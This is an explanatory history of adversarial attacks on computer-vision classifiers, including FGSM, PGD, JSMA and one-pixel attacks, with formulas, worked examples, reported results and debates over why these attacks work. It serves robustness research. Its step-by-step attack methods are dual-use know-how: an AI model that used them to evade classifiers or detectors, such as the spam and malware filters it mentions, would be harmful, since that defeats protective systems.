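# The history of adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision, from FGSM and JSMA to second-generation methods

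## What an adversarial image is and how the first ones were found

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. When the input is a picture, it is called an adversarial image. In a typical case, a neural network labels a photograph of a dog "ostrich" after changes to the pixels too faint to see. Christian Szegedy and six co-authors described such images in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A large research field followed, and ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award. Later networks have the same weakness. In March 2025 the US standards institute NIST (2025) still listed adversarial examples as a problem in need of research, and each of the defences it considered most promising either reduced accuracy or required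 more computing time.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h rows and w columns is a vector of h × w values, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Much of the work in this field, including Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses the same three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the hardest of the three, holds photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

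A classifier takes such a vector and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". Softmax yields probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network classifies the photograph as a dog.

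The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. Here the loss is about 0.41 for "dog" and about 2.41 for "ostrich".

Training a network means lowering the loss on many labelled pictures. For each picture, the computer works out the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Andrej Karpathy's post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* explains how an attacker can use the same calculation to change the picture instead. In training, the picture of a banana stays fixed and the weights move a little, so that the banana score climbs from perhaps 30% to 34%. The attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the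 pixels, which requires no change to the network's code. That gradient shows, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score for the label the attacker wants, and how strongly.

### How large is the change?

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. It is meant to be small, and there are three common ways to measure its size. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value.

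Take a greyscale image of four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1), and two ways of altering it.

| Altered image | Change at each pixel | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | +0.3, 0, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.45, 0.25, 0.65, 0.35) | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are the same size under L2, but the first is smaller under L0 and the second is smaller under L-infinity. An attacker limited by L0 will therefore alter a few pixels heavily, while one limited by L-infinity will alter all of them a little. The largest perturbation a test allows is called the budget, often written as the Greek letter epsilon. A claim that a model resists attack means little without both the distance measure and the budget.

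None of the three distances matches human perception very well. Changing every value of a 150,528-number photograph by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. Turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image gives a smaller L2 distance, exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance is a perfect measure of what people see, and used these three because earlier work had.

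### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack makes the classifier give one chosen wrong answer, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier, since a method that can reach every target can take the nearest one. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are closely related. Akhtar and Mian (2018) point out in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* that an attack on a picture of a dog may only change one breed into another.

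Attacks are also divided by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST's reason for studying white-box attacks, even though such access may seem unrealistic, is that they test a system against the worst case. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels, and can guess from its task what sort of pictures it was trained on.

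### Evasion before deep learning

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before 2013, mostly to get junk mail delivered. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi, Domingos and others, pointed out that data-mining methods assumed the data did not change in response to the data miner, while in spam or fraud detection an opponent was changing the data to avoid detection. Dalvi's group, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) and leave it readable. Spammers were doing much the same by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside pictures, and when filters became able to extract it, they covered the pictures with random noise. Biggio and Roli, who tell this history, also mention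 fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials, which had fooled biometric readers even earlier.

The closest forerunner of the modern attack came from Biggio's own group. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that use a continuous score to sort inputs into harmless and malicious. Their program starts from a malicious input and takes small steps down the gradient of the score. If a step takes the input beyond a fixed distance from the starting point, the program moves it back to that limit. In a toy demonstration on MNIST, they altered a "3" until a linear support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), trained on 100 digits, classified it as a "7", though the picture only weakly resembled a 7.

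Biggio and colleagues ran their main test on PDF files carrying malware. The classifiers counted keywords in each file's structure, and an attacker could add keywords but not safely remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine. Small neural networks seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped where it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often. Much of the networks' apparent robustness had come from the stalled search. The same effect, now called gradient masking, accounted for the good first results of several later defences of image classifiers.

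Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the study of adversarial inputs began in 2014, and the record supports them. NIST credits Biggio's and Szegedy's groups with independently finding gradient-based attacks in the same year. The older work did not involve invisible changes to the input. A spammer, for example, needs a message that people can still read, but does not care if it looks odd.

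### The attack of 2013

Szegedy and his co-authors asked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Write x for the image, with n values, r for the perturbation, t for the target label and C for the function that gives the network's answer. The problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = t and every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The double bars stand for the L2 length, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture.

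The condition C(x + r) = t makes this problem hard to solve. For almost every image, a tiny enough change to the pixels leaves the label unchanged, so the label has no useful gradient to guide a search. The set of images that a deep network labels "ostrich" also has no simple shape, so when a search finds one such image close to the dog, it is hard to show that none is closer.

They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, which changes smoothly:

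minimise c · ‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is small when the network gives the target label a high probability, so minimising the second term moves the image towards "ostrich", while minimising the first keeps it close to the original. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the method squares the distance, which makes it easier to differentiate. Akhtar and Mian note that the method finds the exact solution when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the method finds a small perturbation that is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

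The group solved the penalty problem with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), and the attack has gone by that name since. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature to set the step size, but for a photograph of 150,528 numbers the full table of curvatures would have more than 22 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from the last few gradients without storing the table. "Box-constrained" means that each value must stay between 0 and 1.

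The attacker still has to choose c. If c is very small, distance has little weight, and the search reaches the target label with a needlessly large change. If c is very large, the image hardly changes and is still labelled a dog. The attacker runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, checks the label, adjusts c and runs it again, to find the value that gives the nearest image with the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner describe this step as picking whichever c yields the adversarial image at minimum distance, which fits the formula. Akhtar and Mian describe it as a search for the smallest c that works, but because c multiplies the distance, the smallest c gives the largest perturbation. Each picture takes many optimisation runs, and each run takes many gradients.

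The experiments covered simple classifiers and small networks on MNIST, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and another large network that had learned its features from unlabelled pictures. For every network and every image they tried, the group found an adversarial version that was hard to tell from the original. They reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, gives the L2 distance. Two small networks that misread about 1.6% of clean test digits fell to zero accuracy at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 grey levels out of 255. Three linear classifiers, which misread between 7% and 20% of clean digits, reached zero accuracy at 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14. The least accurate of the five was the hardest to fool, an early hint that accuracy on clean images does not predict robustness.

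On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, less than two grey levels, and the network classified every altered photograph shown in the paper as "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Noise of standard deviation 1, about sixteen times the distortion the attack needed, left the digits barely legible, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Many of the images also fooled networks with other architectures or different training pictures, and adding such images to the training set made a network somewhat harder to fool.

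The inner layers of a network turn a picture into a vector of features, and two photographs of dogs can have similar vectors even if they share almost no pixel values. According to Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, the field was quickly forming the impression that Euclidean distance between such vectors approximates how different two pictures look. Adversarial images troubled vision researchers because they cast doubt on this idea just as the field was starting to rely on it. Pairs of pictures that looked identical got entirely different answers from the network.

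Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial images sit in pockets so improbable that ordinary test pictures never land in them, yet so densely scattered that there is one beside nearly every picture, much as there is a rational number beside every real one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was less surprised, arguing in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that even ten million training images leave big gaps around every one of them, and that training does not reward a network for behaving smoothly inside the gaps. On this view, the network is working as designed. The argument explains reasonably well why training fails to rule out adversarial images, but it is less helpful in explaining why networks trained on different pictures often fail on the same one, since their gaps should lie in different places.

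### Two generations of methods

Surveys often divide the methods that followed into two generations. Akhtar and colleagues introduced this division in the sequel to their review of the field up to the start of 2018. First-generation methods are the core algorithms published before 2018, nearly all of which were tested on image classification. Second-generation methods refine those algorithms and apply them to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene or tracking them through a video.

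The boundary between the two generations is mostly the date of the earlier survey, as the methods did not change abruptly in 2018. That survey already covered attacks beyond classification, and the sequel's chapter on the first generation includes printed images photographed with a phone and several later refinements of the early gradient methods. The labels are useful for sorting a literature that had grown by more than 3,000 papers between the two surveys.

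## Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient

The 2013 attack needs many optimisation runs for each picture. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation. FGSM shifts every pixel value by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down. Attackers now usually repeat this step many times, but the step has hardly changed.

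### Deriving the step

Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen label. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation in advance and looked for the one that does the most damage. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, r for the perturbation, L for the loss and ε for the budget, measured in L-infinity distance. The problem is then:

maximise L(x + r, y) subject to −ε ≤ rᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel value i

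A deep network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, so they replaced it with a linear approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then for a small perturbation

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Each term after the first involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose every rᵢ separately. The product gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows. That gives the whole method:

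adversarial image = x + ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

If three pixel values have the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and each can change by at most 0.1, FGSM changes them by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which raises the approximate loss by 0.092. Moving along the gradient until the first pixel reaches its limit changes them by (+0.1, −0.0125, +0.0025) and raises it by about 0.081. FGSM raises the loss more because it changes every pixel by the full 0.1, including those that have little effect individually, and a photograph has many of those. Under an L2 budget, the best step is along the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts its sign.

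On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. That budget applies to pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not equal 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

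The MNIST perturbations were easy to see. A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, roughly four times the average distortion that the 2013 attack needed on its small MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues justified such a large change by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, they used a much smaller change of 0.007 to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. After the network rescaled its input, this corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

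### The linear explanation

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation within the budget.

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has 784 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM shifts each pixel in the direction that lowers the score, by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 per pixel and 9.8 in total. A score of 5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 99.3%, falls to −4.8, or 0.8%. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift in the score is only 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. FGSM's shift is 28 times that, although both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount.

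In general, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n. With weights of the same size and a photograph of 150,528 values, changing each value by one grey level shifts the score by about 29.5 if the attacker chooses the signs, and by about 0.08 if the signs are random. This explains why Szegedy's group found that heavy noise did less harm than a faint, carefully chosen perturbation.

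Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason. They thought the networks were too linear, whereas Szegedy's group had suspected they were too irregular. Designers build deep networks largely from linear pieces because those are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Decent evidence supported this. An attack that was designed for linear models and needed little computation worked on deep ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the maxout network's logits moved in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of tiny scattered pockets. The account also helps explain why different networks make the same mistakes, which gaps in the training data leave unexplained.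 If the networks learn similar weights from the same task, one perturbation will align with the weights of all of them. To test this, the group gave the maxout network's adversarial digits to two simpler models. On digits that both models got wrong, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The radial basis function network also misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits made against it, but with an average confidence of just 1.2%.

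### The boundary-tilting objection

The linear explanation was generally accepted when Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed it in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They first pointed out that the shift ε × m × n grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score of an unaltered image, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The effect of the shift depends on its ratio to that score, which need not change.

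They checked this by training linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, one on images of 28 by 28 pixels and the other on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

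This test is less decisive than it looks, because enlarging a picture by interpolation adds pixels that mostly copy their neighbours, so the ordinary score is bound to grow along with the attack's effect. The score does not always grow with the number of inputs. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that the output of a two-layer network with random weights stays around 1, while one gradient step of roughly 1/√n of the image's length is enough to flip its sign, so more inputs make such a network easier to fool. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other types of unit. These networks are untrained, however, so the proofs leave open how much of a trained network's weakness comes from the number of inputs.

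Tanay and Griffin's next argument is stronger. They created two classes of 100-by-100 images. The left half was always random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to give no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning the right half grey, and a person would also call that image borderline. This linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce them.

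They also pointed out that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in visibly different ways. The perturbation that fools a linear model on MNIST is easy to see and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible in the image and looks like noise when viewed on its own.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose images have two coordinates, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the second coordinate never varies in the data. The boundary "first coordinate = 0" separates the classes and lies at a distance of 1 from each. The boundary "first coordinate + 10 × second coordinate = 0" has the same accuracy on real images, but it is tilted so that each class is only about 0.1 away from it. An attacker can therefore cross it with a much smaller perturbation,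 mostly by changing the second coordinate.

To show that training can produce such a tilt, Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The weights of the 3-versus-7 classifier pointed within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 and the average 7 when the penalty was strong, and about 83 degrees away from it when the penalty was weak. Weakening the penalty also raised the error rate on test digits and made the perturbations faint and noisy, much like those for GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin therefore suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar way. However, a standard rescaling of the pixels before training brought the extreme tilt back despite the penalty, and they did not know how to regularise a deep network effectively, or whether that was possible.

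Boundaries certainly have room to tilt. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) reports that 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, as do 86 of 784 in MNIST. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, small adversarial perturbations exist at right angles to it. But tilting cannot fully explain adversarial examples either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites earlier work that found adversarial images on the same surface as natural images.

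In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest boundary to each, then for the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so adversarial images fill broad, continuous regions rather than isolated pockets, as Goodfellow's group had argued.

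The same study is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". Adversarial training, which teaches a network on adversarial images (covered later), moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. If straightness were the problem, flatter boundaries should make a network easier to fool. The formula ε × m × n suggests an explanation, since a score can be straight without being steep, and the attacker exploits the steepness. The linear explanation accounts well for how small changes add up once a network's score is steep in some direction. It does not explain why training leaves the score so steep in directions that mean nothing to people, which is the question that tilting addresses. Salvatore and colleagues found in March 2026 that there was still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

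### Many small steps

They also pose a practical problem for the linear explanation. One step works less well than many, which would not be the case if the loss were close to linear within the budget.

Suppose that changing one pixel value by d changes the loss by d − 5d². At d = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.25 moves to d = 0.25. But the loss peaks at d = 0.1, and at 0.25 it is about 0.06 lower than at the start, so the attack has made the network's answer better. An attacker who takes steps of 0.02 and recomputes the slope after each one stops at the peak.

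Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this idea into the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

Here gₖ is the gradient at the current image xₖ and α is the step size. The clip operation moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level out of 255 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This gives every pixel enough steps to change by the full ε, with a few to spare.

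Their other change was meant to avoid trivial mistakes between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The iterative least-likely-class method picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and moves towards it:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(hₖ))

where hₖ is the gradient of the loss for that least likely class. The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants this loss to fall. For a picture of a dog, the target might be "airplane".

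*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested these attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore made little difference, as one would expect if a single long step overshoots. The table gives the accuracy under three other attacks of a network with ordinary training, which labels about 78% of clean images correctly.

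| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Repetition made a huge difference to the targeted attack but very little to the untargeted one. The small effect on the untargeted attack is odd, and it does not reflect a general limit on such attacks. Salvatore and colleagues list a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with a robust accuracy of 0% under a later suite of untargeted tests. Small steps produce finer perturbations, which survive printing and photographing less well and transfer less reliably to other models.

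The difference between one-step and iterative attacks is most dangerous when a defender tests a model with a one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained another copy of Inception v3 on one-step adversarial images. At a perturbation budget of 16, it labelled 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack, close to its accuracy on clean images, but only 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class method.

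### Random starts and projected gradient descent

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained this failure by comparing the loss from a single step with the loss from an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single step reached about 19% of the iterative attack's loss. On the network trained on one-step images it reached 7%, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the iterative attack's (a cosine similarity of 0.02). Plots showed that the loss curved sharply right beside the clean image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further out. Training had made the single-step attack less effective without removing most of the adversarial images, a problem known as gradient masking. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes the same problem in later networks trained with FGSM, where small local peaks in the loss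 very close to the clean image give the step a misleading direction.

To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step first, then computed the gradient and used the rest of the perturbation budget for a sign step. This still requires only one gradient computation, and within the same total budget it was much more effective than FGSM, even on networks with ordinary training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined a random start with many steps. Their attack goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD:

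x₀ = a random image within the budget around x

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. Under an L-infinity budget, this is the same as clipping, so PGD is the basic iterative method with a random start. Under an L2 budget, projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Keeping the sign in the formula is useful because every step then has a known size, however large or small the gradient is.

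A random start also lets the attacker rerun the search from different points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used such restarts to test how much a search might miss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD, and that a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks.

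Their results on networks trained to resist PGD show how much the extra work is worth:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On MNIST, increasing the attack from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while restarting the 40-step attack 20 times lowered it by 2.8 points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness.

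FGSM comes closer to PGD on these networks than it does on ordinary ones. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) attributes this to adversarial training making the loss much less curved around each image, so that a single straight step is less inaccurate. By contrast, the network that Kurakin's group trained on one-step images had a loss so curved near the image that a single step was almost useless. A good score against FGSM may therefore mean either that the network is robust or that its gradient is misleading.

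The conjecture about PGD also has a weakness, because it rests on a few images and a few networks, all with usable gradients. A defender who destroys the gradient can defeat PGD without removing any adversarial images, and many of the later defences that failed did this.

### Sign steps in 2025 and 2026

PGD is still the standard white-box attack under an L-infinity budget. Salvatore and colleagues call it canonical and give the update rule as Mądry's group wrote it, with 8/255 as the usual budget for CIFAR-10. PGD also produces the images for adversarial training, which they describe as the dominant defence. To measure robustness, researchers now prefer AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes a version of PGD called Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Attackers who cannot see a model's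 weights add momentum or random resizing to the PGD step so that their adversarial images transfer better between models. Researchers now use FGSM mainly as a fast way to make training images, usually with added noise to avoid the failure that Tramèr's group found.

Salvatore and colleagues also adapted PGD to explore which images a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise, removed both the sign step and the limit on the size of the change, and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class, such as cat, at least 90% confidence. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the results still looked like noise. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real pictures of a class. The researchers argue that adversarial examples exist because each class takes up so much of the space of possible images that every picture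 lies close to all the classes.

Sign steps are less suitable for measuring the distance to the decision boundary, because they show whether a given budget is enough but not the smallest budget that would work. When Paiton and colleagues needed those distances in November 2026, they solved a penalty problem much like the one from 2013.

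## Attacks that change only a few pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, each as much as possible, whereas a sign step changes every pixel a little. The size of its perturbation is therefore measured by L0 distance, the number of pixels changed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed JSMA as a targeted white-box attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Choosing the pixels is the hard part, and later attacks differ mostly in how much they rely on the gradient to choose them.

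### The forward derivative

The loss gradient assigns one number to each pixel, or 784 numbers to an MNIST digit. Papernot and colleagues left out the loss and differentiated the network's outputs directly. This gives a number for every combination of pixel and class:

∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = the rate at which the output for class j changes as pixel i gets brighter

Mathematicians call the full table of these rates the Jacobian matrix, and the group called it the forward derivative. For an MNIST digit it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries.

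The loss gradient is a blend of the same entries. If the outputs are logits and pⱼ is the probability of class j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a target label t is

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ − ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes. The forward derivative keeps the classes apart, so an attacker can look for pixels that raise the target and lower the others.

The paper illustrates the idea with a tiny network of two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The group trained it to compute logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. They rounded fractional inputs to the nearest whole number, so the inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) should both give 0. The network's output was 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second, which rounds to 1. The forward derivative has a sharp spike in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it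 to find where a small change will have a large effect.

### Choosing the pixels

To turn the forward derivative into a ranking of pixels, write aᵢ for the effect of pixel i on the target class and bᵢ for its combined effect on all the other classes:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

The adversarial saliency map gives each pixel the score

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

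The first condition excludes pixels whose brightening would lower the target class's output, and the second excludes those whose brightening would raise the sum of the other outputs. An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses both inequalities.

Very few single pixels pass both tests. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1. It would raise the target strongly, but it fails because it would also raise the other classes very slightly. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, and fails because it would slightly lower the target. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes with a score of 26.55. JSMA therefore scores pairs of pixels, in a loop:

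1. Compute the forward derivative for the current image.
2. Add up a and b for every pair of remaining pixels, and choose the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The loop greedily changes the best pair of pixels at each step and never restores them. The group used the derivatives of the logits because softmax made the derivatives of the probabilities too extreme.

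The second condition is crude because it gives every rival class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner point out that if brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA does not brighten it. The change would have been useful, since the least likely class has almost no chance of becoming the prediction.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to make the network misread each one as each of the other nine digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack brightened pixels two at a time and could change up to 56 pairs, or 14.5% of the image. It succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. Each attempt took less than a second.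 The hardest digits to produce were 1 and 7, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, probably because the attack could add strokes but not erase them. A version that darkened pixels instead succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

The group also tested whether people could still read the altered digits, using 349 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changed. When the attack changed individual pixels by at most 0.7 of the full range, participants did about as well as on the originals.

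Participants said whether each picture showed a digit and which one, but were not asked whether it looked tampered with. Their answers show that most altered digits remained legible, which is enough to make them adversarial examples. The answers do not establish the paper's conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

JSMA searches pairs of pixels at every step, so it does not scale to large pictures. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and JSMA treats every colour value as a separate pixel. Searching all the pairs would take about 69 billion operations at every step. When Carlini and Wagner removed the search over pairs, the success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture. Their own L0 attack, covered in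 the next section, starts with every pixel and discards the least useful ones. It changed fewer pixels than JSMA on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the pixels JSMA changes can be obvious, and reduced the number of changed pixels to one. A 32-by-32 colour picture allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, too many to try them all, so they searched with differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses without using gradients.

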